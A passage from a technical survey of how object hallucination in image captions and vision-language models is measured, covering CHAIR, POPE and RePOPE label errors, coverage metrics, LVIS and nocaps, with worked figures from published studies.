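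The cake photograph shows how the sources interact. The longer caption from the previous section, "A woman cutting a cake on a table with chairs, a bottle and a clock behind her", names six categories. The table gives the caption's per-object rate, first with the photograph as annotated and then with one thing changed at a time.

| | Reference captions alone | Masks alone | Both (CHAIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
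| As annotated | 3/6 | 0/6 | 0/6 |
| The annotators missed the clock | 3/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| The table is a coffee table, with no mask | 3/6 | 1/6 | 0/6 |
| The caption adds a vase that isn't there | 4/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| The caption adds the window | 3/6 | 0/6 | 0/6 |

If the clock's label is missing, CHAIR counts a correct mention of the clock as false and marks the whole sentence as hallucinated. Corrected masks such as COCO-ReM's could fix this, but few of the images used in CHAIR tests have human-checked ones. CHAIR doesn't check mentions of the window, so the score would be the same if the wall had no window.

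The union can also hide real errors. If one of the five reference writers called a kitchen counter a table, the check will not count "table" as an error in any model's caption for that image.

### What the 2018 study found

Rohrbach and colleagues tested captioning systems of the time, which wrote about nine words per image, on the Karpathy test images. They tested most of the systems twice, once after ordinary training and once after further training to raise CIDEr directly.

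| Model | CIDEr | Sentences with a hallucinated object | CIDEr after CIDEr training | Sentences with a hallucinated object after CIDEr training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 17.7% | 93.0 | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 15.4% | 103.9 | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 10.8% | 106.7 | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 8.4% | 117.2 | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 8.3% | 120.6 | 10.4% |
| Neural Baby Talk | 105.1 | 7.4% | not tested | not tested |

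After ordinary training, models with higher CIDEr scores mostly hallucinated less. Further training to maximise CIDEr raised the CIDEr scores of all five models, but it also raised the hallucination rates of three. TopDown changed the most, with its CIDEr score rising by almost 10 points and the share of its sentences with an invented object rising from 8.4% to 13.6%. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr doesn't penalise invented objects enough.

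Part of the increase may come from how the models chose their words. After the extra CIDEr training, Att2In's rate was 12.2% when it compared five candidate sentences at a time. When it took the most likely word at each step, its rate was 10.8%, the same as before that training.

CIDEr can give a caption that mentions a nonexistent object a higher score than one that doesn't. In one of the study's examples, Neural Baby Talk described a woman on a cell phone as sitting on a bench that wasn't there and got a CIDEr score of 0.87, while TopDown didn't mention a bench and got 0.54. Across individual captions, the standard scores had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.32 with the absence of hallucinated objects.

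The models also made more errors on unfamiliar scenes. TopDown's rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3% on a split of COCO where the test captions contained pairs of objects that never appeared together in training, and to 12.1% on a split that left some objects out of training.

To find out where the errors came from, Rohrbach and colleagues trained an image model to predict objects from the image alone and a language model to predict the next word from the previous words alone. One caption for a plate of food with broccoli mentioned a fork that was not there. In its place, the language model predicted fork, spoon and bowl, while the image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. Captioning systems that hallucinated more tended to make errors like the language model's.

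Mechanical Turk workers rated captions from five models for 500 images on a scale from 1 to 5. CIDEr's correlation with the ratings was 0.28, and adding CHAIR's per-sentence result raised it to 0.32. METEOR's correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.30 and SPICE's from 0.25 to 0.28. CHAIR therefore adds something people care about, but the improvement is small, and even the combined scores predict the ratings poorly.

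### The dining table problem

Furniture accounted for 20 to 50% of the hallucinated objects, depending on the model, and dining table was the most often hallucinated category in all but one model. The words "sitting" and "top" often came just before the hallucinated table. Rohrbach and colleagues conclude that the models had learned two common scenes, a person sitting at a table and an object sitting on top of one.

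That is plausible, but dining table is also one of the categories where CHAIR's true set is least reliable. COCO has no separate categories for desks, coffee tables or side tables. If a model correctly calls one of these a "table", CHAIR counts the word as a hallucination unless a reference caption also says "table", and writers often leave tables out. If each of the five writers independently has a 20% chance of mentioning a coffee table, all five leave it out about a third of the time. Hsu and colleagues dropped "table" from their word list because it often doesn't refer to a dining table.

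The 2018 study doesn't report how many of the flagged tables were actually in the images, so the size of the artefact is unknown. Even if every furniture error were a labelling problem, at least half of each model's hallucinated objects would remain. The artefact could still have a large effect on a comparison between two models if one writes "table" much more often than the other. Recomputing the rates without that word would be an easy way to check.

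### Long captions in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use CHAIR mostly on the long captions that vision-language models write. They usually give the model 500 random images from the 2014 validation set and a prompt such as "Please describe this image in detail". *SAGE* (Shukla and Kira, 2026) does this with limits of 256 and 512 tokens, and *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026) uses the same number of images and almost the same prompt.

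In 2018 a caption was a single sentence, but now it can be a long paragraph, and the "per-sentence" rate usually means the share of whole captions with an error. If 5% of a model's object mentions are wrong and the errors are independent, a caption that names three objects has a 14% chance of containing an error and one that names ten has a 40% chance, although the model is equally accurate per mention.

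Hallucinated objects also tend to appear late in a caption. In the 2018 captions, they appeared at the sixth word on average. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, found the same tendency in six open models. They tested seven methods that use a model's internal signals or output probabilities to predict which objects CHAIR will flag. Guessing that later objects are more likely to be wrong did almost as well as the best method, averaging 80.5 against 81.3, where 50 is chance.

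Studies also differ in what they count. LLaVA-1.5-7B has very different per-object rates in three 2026 studies.

| Study | Rate | How it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Lee | 14.4% | CHAIR on 500 images |
| Chen, Yang and colleagues | 25.1% | CHAIR on 5,000 images, counting each object only at its first mention and ignoring "orange" |
| Hsu and colleagues | 28.2% | Masks alone as the true set, 2,000 images, ignoring "table" and mentions that claim nothing |

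Counting only the first mention of each object probably raises the rate, because captions are likely to mention the main objects more than once, and those are usually real. Leaving out the reference captions also raises it. A CHAIR figure from one paper therefore can't serve as a baseline for another.

Even within one paper, small differences in hallucination rate mean little, because a rate near 20% on 500 captions has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Shukla and Kira report that *SAGE*, a method that adjusts a model's attention to the image during captioning, improved on the best competing method by 10.65% on average. But that average counts three of its ten comparisons as improvements although *SAGE* did worse in them. On Qwen2-VL-7B, for instance, 21.1% of *SAGE*'s captions had a hallucinated object, against 20.1% for a rival method, and the results list this as a 4.9%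 improvement. With the three signs corrected, the average improvement is about 7.5%.

### Words that make no claim

CHAIR matches words without regard to their context. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that it often counted "orange" as a hallucinated object when Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B were describing a colour, and they removed the word from their main analysis. CHAIR also counts hallucinated people when a caption says an empty park would be a great place for people to enjoy an afternoon, and a hallucinated cat when a caption quotes the word "cat" from a shirt. It misses errors of number, too. A caption that describes one person on the left and another on the right gets a perfect score even if only the person on the left is there.

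One study measured the effect of words that didn't refer to objects in the image by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 remove them from the captions. This removed 10 to 15% of the objects for three of the newer models. The ranking of the detection methods barely changed, so these words seem to matter less when researchers compare methods on the same captions.

A caption can name an object without claiming that it is there. Hsu and colleagues call such mentions non-assertive and sort them into four kinds. To study them, they built NAME-Bench, a set of 25,497 object mentions from captions by five models. GPT-4o labelled the mentions from the text alone, and two people who checked 250 of them agreed with its labels about 91% of the time.

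The table shows how often CHAIR counts each kind as a hallucination, as a range across the five models. *THRONE* (2024), a later metric, uses language models to judge whether a caption implies that an object is present.

| Kind of mention | Example | CHAIR | *THRONE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | "possibly a remote control" | 49–59% | 55–62% |
| Depictive | "a painting of a ship" | 36–52% | 58–66% |
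| Purpose | "a bench for people to sit on" | 34–38% | 29–62% |
| Negation | "no cars are visible" | 30–68% | 0–14% |
| All four | | 46–54% | 48–55% |

The rates are around half rather than 100% because the object is often in the image anyway. Using language models as judges fixes the errors caused by negation but few others. When Hsu and colleagues replaced *THRONE*'s small judges with Llama-3.1-8B, it still counted 41% of the newer models' non-assertive mentions as hallucinations.

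False alarms from non-assertive mentions hardly mattered for early captioning systems, which learned from COCO captions that almost never mention an absent object. They hardly matter for LLaVA-1.5 either, since only 1.3% of its object mentions are non-assertive and 28.2% of its claims are wrong. In the four newer models, 4.2 to 5.0% of mentions are non-assertive and only 5.7 to 8.9% of claims are wrong, so false alarms make up a much larger share of the mentions flagged as errors.

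In 1,000 object mentions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 50 are non-assertive, and CHAIR counts 49% of these, or about 25, as hallucinations. The other 950 are claims. About 63 of them (6.6%) name an object with no mask, and CHAIR counts 68% of those, or about 43, as hallucinations. More than a third of the hallucinations that CHAIR reports are therefore not claims. Hsu and colleagues put this share at 28 to 37% for the four newer models and about 2% for LLaVA-1.5. As a result, CHAIR understates how much models have improved. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinates about four times as often as Qwen2.5-VL-7B by CHAIR's count, but about six times as often when only claims are counted.

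The share of false alarms depends on whether a hedge counts as a claim. A reader told there is "possibly a bird" might reasonably object if there is no bird. Hedges make up about half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's non-assertive mentions in the benchmark. If they count as claims, and ordinary captions contain a similar mix, the share of false alarms drops from over a third to about a sixth.

Hsu and colleagues excluded from NAME-Bench about 45% of the mentions first labelled non-assertive, because they were compounds such as "orange juice" or fitted none of the four kinds. They used COCO's masks to decide which objects were present, but the masks miss some objects, so some claims counted as wrong are true. The benchmark does make it easy to spot misleading progress, where a method lowers a model's CHAIR rate by making it hedge or negate less often.

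### Scores that reward saying little

CHAIR does not penalize a caption for what it leaves out, so a model that describes the cake photograph as "A woman" has a per-object rate of 0/1. Several methods described in the previous sections lowered hallucination partly by naming fewer things. Rohrbach and colleagues defended the choice by arguing that captions are summaries. They cited a movie-description contest whose judges cared more about correctness than detail, and a study in which some visually impaired readers preferred complete captions and others preferred correct ones. They also recommended further work on measuring missed objects.

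Many papers now report a coverage measure alongside CHAIR. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) adds recall, the share of annotated objects that a caption mentions, and caption length in words. For the cake photograph, "A woman cutting a cake on a table" mentions 3 of the 7 labelled categories and the longer caption mentions 6. Both have a CHAIR rate of zero, so only recall reflects the extra objects in the longer caption. Length is a weaker check because a long caption can mention few objects, as RLAIF-V's did.

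AMBER's version of recall, called Cover, uses the benchmark's own lists of visible objects. Shukla and Kira report it alongside the per-object rate, which shows a trade-off that the rate alone would not show. On Qwen2-VL-7B, 6.1% of the objects in *SAGE*'s captions were wrong and the captions covered 61.5% of the annotated objects, compared with 6.7% and 64.9% for one rival method. *SAGE* had a lower hallucination rate but also lower coverage, though neither difference is large.

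Other papers combine the two in one number. *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* (2025) uses a score based on the F-measure:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R),

where P is precision, R is recall and β sets how much recall matters. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* uses β = 0.2 in OPOPE, a version of the POPE test that checks whether a caption mentions certain objects instead of asking the model about them. It justifies the low value by noting that a faithful caption need not mention everything. The choice can decide which model wins.

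| | Precision | Recall | F with β = 0.2 | F with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 95% | 30% | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Thorough model | 85% | 80% | 0.85 | 0.82 |

With β = 0.2, a model that leaves out 70% of the objects scores higher than one that leaves out 20%. A score that combines precision and recall in this way therefore isn't evidence that a method has kept its captions complete, and readers need to see the two separately.

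A common length limit doesn't fully solve the problem either. Under the 64-token limit in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, the new method's captions still averaged about 28 words, compared with about 50 for the original model. According to the paper, the most important control still missing is a comparison at matched length, with people judging quality.

Like CHAIR, coverage measured against COCO's labels ignores objects outside those labels, so a caption gets no credit for mentioning the window. When Long and colleagues trained a model to target such a measure, it learned to mention COCO's categories and little else.

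### Metrics without a fixed list

Several newer metrics are designed to check any object. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to pick out the objects in a caption. It collects reference objects from the human captions and an object detector, then matches the two lists one to one by similarity of meaning. An object with no similar partner counts as a likely hallucination. On COCO captions that people annotated for hallucinations, ALOHa correctly identified 13.6% more hallucinated objects than CHAIR. On nocaps, a dataset with many objects outside COCO's categories, it identified 30.8% more.

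The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes a different method, OpenCHAIR. A text-to-image model generates images from captions that name a wide variety of objects, and a language model then decides which objects in a new caption are hallucinated. Nobody has to outline objects in the images, but a generated image may not match its original caption and can contain things that the caption doesn't mention.

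*OVFact* (2025) proposes a metric for long captions and criticises two earlier metrics. It faults THRONE for still needing object labels and a fixed list of categories, and ALOHa for favouring short captions, since a caption with fewer objects is more likely to match them all.

Dropping the list can also cause a metric to count correct details as hallucinations, which is the problem CHAIR was designed to avoid. CHAIR ignores the window in the cake photograph, so a caption that correctly mentions the window isn't penalized. A metric that checks every object would count the window as a hallucination unless the object detector found it, because none of the five reference captions mentions it.

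The same applies to strong language models used as judges. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) points out that such judges typically compare a caption with human captions or annotations, and that word-matching metrics such as CHAIR can't detect a wrong colour, state or position. The study therefore had people check the captions against the images.

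## Asking models whether an object is present

A model can lower its CHAIR rate by naming fewer objects, but not if it has to answer a question about each object. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. It asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" and takes the correct answers from COCO's object annotations. POPE doesn't use the reference captions, so what their writers left out doesn't affect the score. But it also can't use them to fill in missing labels, as CHAIR does, so it may count an object as absent when it is in the image but unlabelled.

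### How POPE chooses its questions

To build POPE, Li and colleagues took 500 images from COCO's validation set, each with at least three labelled objects, and wrote six questions per image. Three ask about labelled categories, so the answer is yes. The other three ask about categories without a label, and the answer is recorded as no. POPE's three versions differ in how they choose the supposedly absent objects.

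| Version | Absent objects it asks about | Possible choices for the cake photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any three unlabelled categories | zebra, skis, toilet |
| Popular | The three unlabelled categories that are most common in the dataset | car, cup, bowl |
| Adversarial | The three unlabelled categories that most often appear alongside the labelled ones | fork, cup, bowl |

Each version has 1,500 "yes" and 1,500 "no" questions. The "yes" questions are the same in all three.

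The popular and adversarial versions target a weakness that Li and colleagues had found in models' captions. In captions from four models, on average, 42 to 55% of the hallucinated objects per image were among COCO's ten most common categories.

The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" that the model gets right). A model that always answers yes has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 66.7. Some of the 2023 models did little better. MultiModal-GPT answered yes to every question in two of the versions, and LLaVA answered yes at least 95% of the time. The best model, InstructBLIP, scored 89.3 on the random version, 83.5 on the popular one and 78.5 on the adversarial one.

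Li and colleagues present POPE as more stable than CHAIR. In their test, LLaVA's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across four wordings of the question, while its CHAIR rate had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across four wordings of a caption request. This is weak evidence, because a model that says yes to almost everything gets an F1 of about 66.7 however the question is worded. A better argument for POPE is that models' answers match their captions. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, and MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445 and mentioned five.

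### Treating unlabelled objects as absent

The "no" answers are correct only if every unlabelled category is absent. If the annotators overlooked a half-hidden cup in the cake photograph, a model that notices it and says yes is marked as hallucinating. The popular and adversarial versions make such errors more likely, because they ask about the objects that are most likely to be in such a scene.

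The source of the labels affects POPE scores. When Li and colleagues rebuilt POPE with labels from SEEM, an automatic segmentation tool, InstructBLIP's adversarial F1 fell from 78.5 to 72.0. MiniGPT-4's fell from 71.4 to 62.7, which put it below LLaVA, which said yes to 99% of the questions. They attribute the drop to SEEM's finer division of images into objects. They also used SEEM to extend POPE to two other image collections, A-OKVQA and GQA, so the reference answers there depend on the tool's accuracy.

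*Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes POPE-R, the first correction of POPE's human labels. POPE-R corrects errors such as a plate labelled as a bowl and a computer monitor labelled as a TV. It also removes questions that people couldn't settle, such as whether a table with only a bag on it is a dining table. On the random version, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 85.8% to 91.2%. Its recall rose from 78.2% to 89.5%, which suggests that many of the errors were objects labelled as present that weren't there. The paper doesn't give the number of labels changed.

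### What RePOPE found

In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked all of POPE's COCO questions. Two people looked at each of the 500 images and agreed on whether each object asked about was visible, not visible or ambiguous.

| POPE's answer | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (same questions in all versions) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No, random version | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
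| No, popular version | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No, adversarial version | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| No, all versions | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

So the "yes" answers were wrong more than five times as often as the "no" answers. The later stages of labelling evidently did not remove all the false labels from COCO's lenient first stage. Because annotators overlook things, one might have expected the "no" answers to be wrong more often.

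Most of the wrong "yes" answers come from lookalikes or related objects. Annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, parsley as broccoli, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. The wrong "no" answers come from objects that are hard to see, such as people in the background or behind glass, chairs hidden by a tennis player, and a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw.

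The ambiguous cases come from unclear definitions. A teddy bear might count as a bear, a motorcycle as a motorised bicycle and an airport vehicle as a car, and COCO's annotators were inconsistent about all of these. Looking at the images more carefully wouldn't settle such questions, so Neuhaus and Hein removed them. They corrected the answers for the other errors.

They then scored 17 models with both sets of labels. The table shows six of them, with F1 averaged over the three versions.

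| Model | Share of "yes" answers on POPE | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1 (1st) | 91.3 (10th) |
| Ovis2-8B | 45.5% | 90.0 (2nd) | 94.1 (3rd) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9 (3rd) | 94.2 (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 58.3% | 88.8 (11th) | 88.2 (17th) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7 (12th) | 94.1 (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4 (14th) | 92.9 (4th) |

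The models that dropped in the ranking tend to be those that answer "yes" most often. Under the original labels, a model got credit for answering "yes" when a scooter was labelled as a motorcycle, and a model that correctly answered "no" lost a point. After the correction, "yes" is the right answer to only about 43% of the remaining questions, so answering "yes" too readily lowers a model's score more. On the random version, InternVL2.5-26B's count of false "yes" answers rose from 60 to 111, and the count nearly doubled for most models.

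The top 11 models on POPE were within 1.3 points of each other, so their original order meant little, and the fall from first to tenth place is less dramatic than it sounds. The corrected labels separate the models more clearly, with Ovis2-4B now 2.9 points ahead of InternVL2.5-26B.

### Why the error rate looks so different from COCO's own estimate

COCO's creators, Lin and colleagues, estimated that eight workers find over 99% of the categories present in an image. RePOPE's 0.3% error rate on random "no" questions is not directly comparable, because it is a share of the categories without a label, nearly all of which are absent.

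The RePOPE figures allow a rough estimate of the share of object categories present in an image that COCO's annotators found. Suppose POPE's images have five labelled categories each on average, which leaves 75 unlabelled. About five of the 1,500 random "no" questions should have been "yes", so an unlabelled category is present about once in 300 cases, and each image has about 75/300 = 0.25 missed categories. RePOPE confirmed 76.9% of the labels it checked, or about 3.85 of the five. The annotators therefore found about 3.85 of every 4.1 categories present, or 94%.

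Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, since two would give about 97% and twelve about 87%. The estimate also leaves out the ambiguous cases. Still, COCO's presence labels probably miss more than 1% of categories by RePOPE's standard. Part of the gap arises because RePOPE's labellers looked for one named object at a time, which makes a half-hidden chair easier to find.

The 13.1% that Penquitt and colleagues found missing can't be compared with either figure, because it is a share of individual objects.

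### How many apparent hallucinations are label errors

A label error rate of 2.2% can matter a lot for a model that makes few mistakes. On the adversarial version, it means that the object was present in 33 of the 1,500 questions labeled "no". By the original labels, PaliGemma2-3B wrongly said yes only 64 times. If it had said yes to all 33 mislabeled questions, label errors would account for about half of its apparent hallucinations.

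The actual share of wrong labels among these apparent errors is smaller. With the corrected labels, PaliGemma2-3B has 1,057 correct "yes" answers on the random version and 1,065 on the adversarial one. Both versions include the same original "yes" questions, so the difference of eight comes from questions whose labels were corrected from "no" to "yes", about five in the random version and 33 in the adversarial one. The model must therefore have said yes to 8 to 13 of those 33, which is 13 to 20% of its 64 apparent errors.

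Ambiguous questions account for more. After the correction, the model's false "yes" answers on the adversarial version fell only from 64 to 57, but the 57 include new errors on questions whose label changed from "yes" to "no". There were at least 19 of these new errors, because the count on the random version rose from 10 to 29. So at least 64 − 57 + 19 = 26 of the original 64, or about 41%, disappeared because the object was present or its presence was unclear.

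An earlier audit found a similar share for a related model. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked the 137 cases where PaliGemma answered yes to one of POPE's 4,500 "no" questions. The object was present in 35 (25.5%) and its presence was ambiguous in 31 (22.6%), leaving 71 clear hallucinations. Because the audit checked only answers that had counted against the model, it could only raise the model's score. Unlike RePOPE, it did not look for answers wrongly marked correct, such as the scooter that the model called a motorcycle.

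The better a model is, the larger the share of its apparent errors that come from the labels. Suppose that 2.2% of the "no" questions are mislabelled and that a model says yes to 90% of those. Leaving out ambiguous cases, the share depends on how often the model says yes to objects that really are absent:

| How often the model says yes to an absent object | Share of its apparent hallucinations that are label errors |
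|---|---|
| 20% | 9% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 1% | 67% |

Because of label errors, a perfect model would still get a hallucination rate of 2.2% on POPE. Augustin and colleagues conclude that POPE is saturated and can no longer separate good models. The models they tested were right on about 96% of the POPE questions whose correct answer is no, but on only about 49% of such questions in DASH-B, their own set of harder images. DASH-B consists of images that had already fooled two other models, so a low score on it isn't a typical hallucination rate, but it does show that models with near-perfect POPE scores can still be easy to fool.

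Correcting the labels doesn't fix the saturation. Neuhaus and Hein note that many models still get over 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions right on RePOPE.

### When label gaps change a comparison

Missing labels have much less effect when the differences between methods are large. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this for contrastive decoding, a family of methods for reducing hallucination. These methods run a model twice, once normally and once with a degraded input such as a noisy image, and favour the words whose scores drop most in the degraded run. *CONCOR* has the model pick the visible object from five options, one labelled and four unlabelled, and measures how much each method raises the labelled object's score relative to the others.

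To simulate missing labels, the researchers removed 10% or 20% of the object annotations from 200 COCO images and rebuilt the questions. In some runs every object was equally likely to lose its annotation, and in others small objects were more likely to lose theirs. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B under nine conditions, including one with all labels in place.

| Method | Average correction towards the labelled object, range over nine conditions | Accuracy, range over nine conditions |
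|---|---|---|
| AvisC | 3.23 to 3.26 | 78.5 to 82.0% |
| SID | 1.21 to 1.32 | 76.5 to 82.0% |
| ICD | 0.37 to 0.38 | 72.0 to 77.5% |
| VCD | 0.02 to 0.04 | 64.5 to 72.0% |
| No method | not applicable | 64.0 to 71.5% |

The four methods ranked the same by average correction in all nine conditions. This is unsurprising because each method's correction is at least about three times the next one's, and removing labels barely changed the corrections. The ranking by accuracy was less stable. AvisC led SID by 4 points with all the labels but trailed it by 1 point in one of the conditions. VCD was less accurate than using no method with all the labels, but more accurate in three of the conditions with small objects missing. With 200 images, a one-point difference is only two questions.

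The simulation tests only the effect of removing labels from COCO, which already lacks some. It doesn't test the effect of false labels, which were the more common error in POPE. Removing 10% of the annotations removes fewer than 10% of the presence labels, because many images have several objects of the same category.

False "yes" labels matter most when the systems under comparison differ in how readily they say yes. Chen, Li and colleagues also ran the four methods on POPE, where SID scored 84.7% and AvisC 84.5%. SID wrongly said yes to 8.9% of the "no" questions, compared with 8.1% for the unmodified model and 7.0% for AvisC. SID made up for these errors by saying yes more often when the labelled answer was yes, but about one in eleven of those labels is wrong according to RePOPE.

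A POPE gap of ten points between two models is therefore unlikely to come from label errors. A gap of one or two points could, especially on the adversarial version or if one model answers yes much more often than the other. A POPE error rate of 2 or 3% is also a poor measure of how often a model hallucinates. RePOPE's corrected answers are public, but not all researchers have switched to them. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses them for its COCO questions, while the description of POPE in *Beyond Logits* (November 2026) doesn't mention any correction.

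## Choosing and collecting better references and labels

A test of captions usually asks one of four questions, and COCO's annotations can help with three of them.

| Question | What COCO offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the caption read as a person's would? | Five reference captions per image, or 40 for the c40 images | Any description longer than a sentence |
| Is it true? | Masks and reference captions together, for 80 categories | Windows, plates, colours, positions, actions |
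| Is it complete? | Presence labels, for 80 categories | Everything else in view, since the caption writers left things out too |
| Does it serve a blind reader? | Nothing | COCO's writers didn't know who would read their captions |

Answering the last question requires blind participants. Sighted raters are a poor substitute because they can see whatever a caption leaves out. Cheng and colleagues report that their CapArena voters were all graduate students without visual impairments. Blind readers also differ in their preferences, so the test has to specify what the reader wants the caption for.

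### Longer human descriptions

Long descriptions of COCO's images already exist. In *Connecting Vision and Language with Localized Narratives*, Pont-Tuset, Uijlings and colleagues (2019) had annotators describe each image aloud while moving a mouse over the things they mentioned, then type out their own recordings. The collection covers all 123,000 COCO training and validation images. Each image took 145 seconds, including 104 seconds of typing, so describing 5,000 new images this way would take about 200 hours.

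The descriptions in *DOCCI* (Onoe, Rane and colleagues, 2024) are longer still. Annotators wrote them in three stages, first listing the objects, then merging the list into a draft, and finally adding detail.

| Collection | Images | Descriptions per image | Words per description | Things named per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 123,287 | 5 | 10.5 | 3.6 nouns |
| Localized Narratives | 848,749, including COCO's | 1 for most, 5 for 5,000 COCO images | 36.5 | 10.8 nouns |
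| Stanford Visual Paragraphs | 19,561, from COCO | 1 | 61.9 | 17.0 nouns |
| DOCCI | 14,847 new photographs | 1 | 135.9 | 17.7 objects |

The last column combines two kinds of count. For DOCCI, a language model counted the objects and included parts, such as a car's tyres. Most of the extra words in DOCCI's descriptions cover properties and arrangement, with an average of 5.3 colours and 11.5 spatial relations per description. Onoe and colleagues showed people five similar photographs and one description, and the participants picked the right photograph 97.1% of the time.

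Length is only a rough guide to content. *Connecting What to Say With Where to Look* estimates that at least 20% of the words in the narratives for COCO's validation images refer to nothing in the picture, as in "in this image, I can see". Pont-Tuset and colleagues checked 1,582 nouns and verbs in 100 COCO narratives and found 98.0% correct, or about one wrong noun or verb for every three narratives.

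Longer references don't fix the problems with overlap scores either. Pont-Tuset and colleagues trained two captioning models on the narratives and gave the second one the annotator's mouse trace, which indicates which parts of the image to describe and in what order. With the trace, CIDEr-D on the COCO validation images rose from 0.293 to 1.065. Much of the first model's low score therefore came from describing different things than the one annotator it was scored against, or describing them in a different order.

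DOCCI also has only one description per image, and its scores depend heavily on style. A model fine-tuned on COCO captions got a CIDEr score of 0.0 on DOCCI, while the same model fine-tuned on DOCCI got 16.0. All the photographs come from one researcher and his family, and most were taken in the United States.

People also miss things when they write at length. In 2024, raters who compared DOCCI's human-written descriptions with GPT-4V's for 100 images preferred the human ones for detail 89% of the time. A year later, Cheng and colleagues used DOCCI's descriptions in CapArena and found that the human experts sometimes overlooked details that GPT-4o included. *Describe Anything* (2025), a paper on describing chosen regions of images and videos, shows how such omissions can affect evaluation. A GPT judge that was given only the reference, not the video, counted correct details as hallucinations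 because the reference lacked them.

Anyone commissioning new descriptions should expect to supervise the writers closely. *ImageInWords* (2024) reports occasional careless work, filler such as "This is a", and adjectives that the image did not support. More than one annotator worked on each description in turn, and the organisers sent them feedback on specific samples.

### Labels that record what people checked

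LVIS avoids POPE's problem of treating overlooked objects as absent, because its labels record what people looked for. Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019), in *LVIS*, gave each category two sets of COCO images:

- In the positive set, the category is present and annotators tried to outline every instance.
- In the negative set, up to five annotators looked for the category, and none of them found it.

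Evaluators ignore images in neither set when they score that category. A flag also marks positive images where some instances have no outline, such as in a crowd. This applies to about 9% of cases, and detectors aren't penalized there for finding extra objects.

Suppose a model's caption of the cake photograph mentions plates, a candle and a curtain, none of which are among COCO's 80 categories. If LVIS annotators had outlined the plates, looked for candles and found none, and never looked for curtains, the plates would count as correct, the candle would count as a hallucination and the curtain would not be scored.

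LVIS annotators visited each image repeatedly to find objects. Each annotator saw what earlier ones had marked and had to add a new category or skip the image. After three skips, the image left the queue. This stage ran twice, and only categories found both times were kept. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the later stages on 5,000 images, the two sets of annotations agreed with an average F1 of 0.87, so LVIS labels are repeatable but not free of error.

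Partial checking is enough to score detectors, since three models trained on COCO got nearly the same box AP under both sets of labels (38.2 vs. 38.8, 40.6 vs. 40.9, and 47.8 vs. 48.6).

LVIS works less well for free captions. For each of its 1,203 categories, Gupta and colleagues aimed to confirm the category's absence in 1% of the images, which gives about 12 confirmed absences per image. They also labeled each category in at most 1% of the images, so most photographs of people have no person label. Annotators therefore checked only about 15 categories per image, and most objects that a caption names would go unscored. LVIS suits yes-or-no tests better, because the designer can limit the questions to categories that annotators checked. But annotators drew the images for confirming absences at random, so most of the "no" questions would be easy, like those in POPE's random version.

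LVIS labels need to be kept with the sets that record which categories were checked in each image. *A Benchmark of Long-tailed Instance Segmentation with Noisy Labels* (2022) notes that some objects in LVIS are not annotated and are treated as background. Treating every unlabelled object as absent brings back the problem that LVIS was designed to avoid.

### Objects beyond COCO's list

nocaps tests whether a model can describe things that COCO captions rarely or never mention. Agrawal, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *nocaps*, took 15,100 images from Open Images, a collection with boxes for 600 object types, more than 500 of which hardly occur in COCO captions. They collected 11 captions per image, ten as references and one as a human baseline.

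The nocaps caption writers used nearly the same form as COCO's, but they also saw a list of the objects in the picture. In a pilot without the list, a writer called a red panda a brown rodent. The instructions said that writers did not have to mention every object, but the list probably made them mention more, so mention rates from nocaps are not comparable with COCO's.

The validation images fall into three groups, depending on whether all, some or none of their objects are on COCO's list. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions written by people and for those generated by Up-Down, a captioning model trained on COCO.

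| | COCO objects only | Mixed | No COCO objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | 75.4 | 63.2 | 34.7 |
| Up-Down, forced to use the correct object names | 72.7 | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| Human captions | 83.3 | 85.5 | 91.4 |

Supplying the names more than doubled the model's score on unfamiliar objects, so most of its difficulty was in naming them. The human lead was measured in 2018, so it isn't evidence about current models. nocaps captions average 11 words, only one more than COCO's, so the benchmark tests a wider vocabulary but does little about omission. A designer who needs labels for checking whether captions are true could use Open Images' separate records of which categories people confirmed as present or absent, which nocaps doesn't use.

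### Model-written references and model judges

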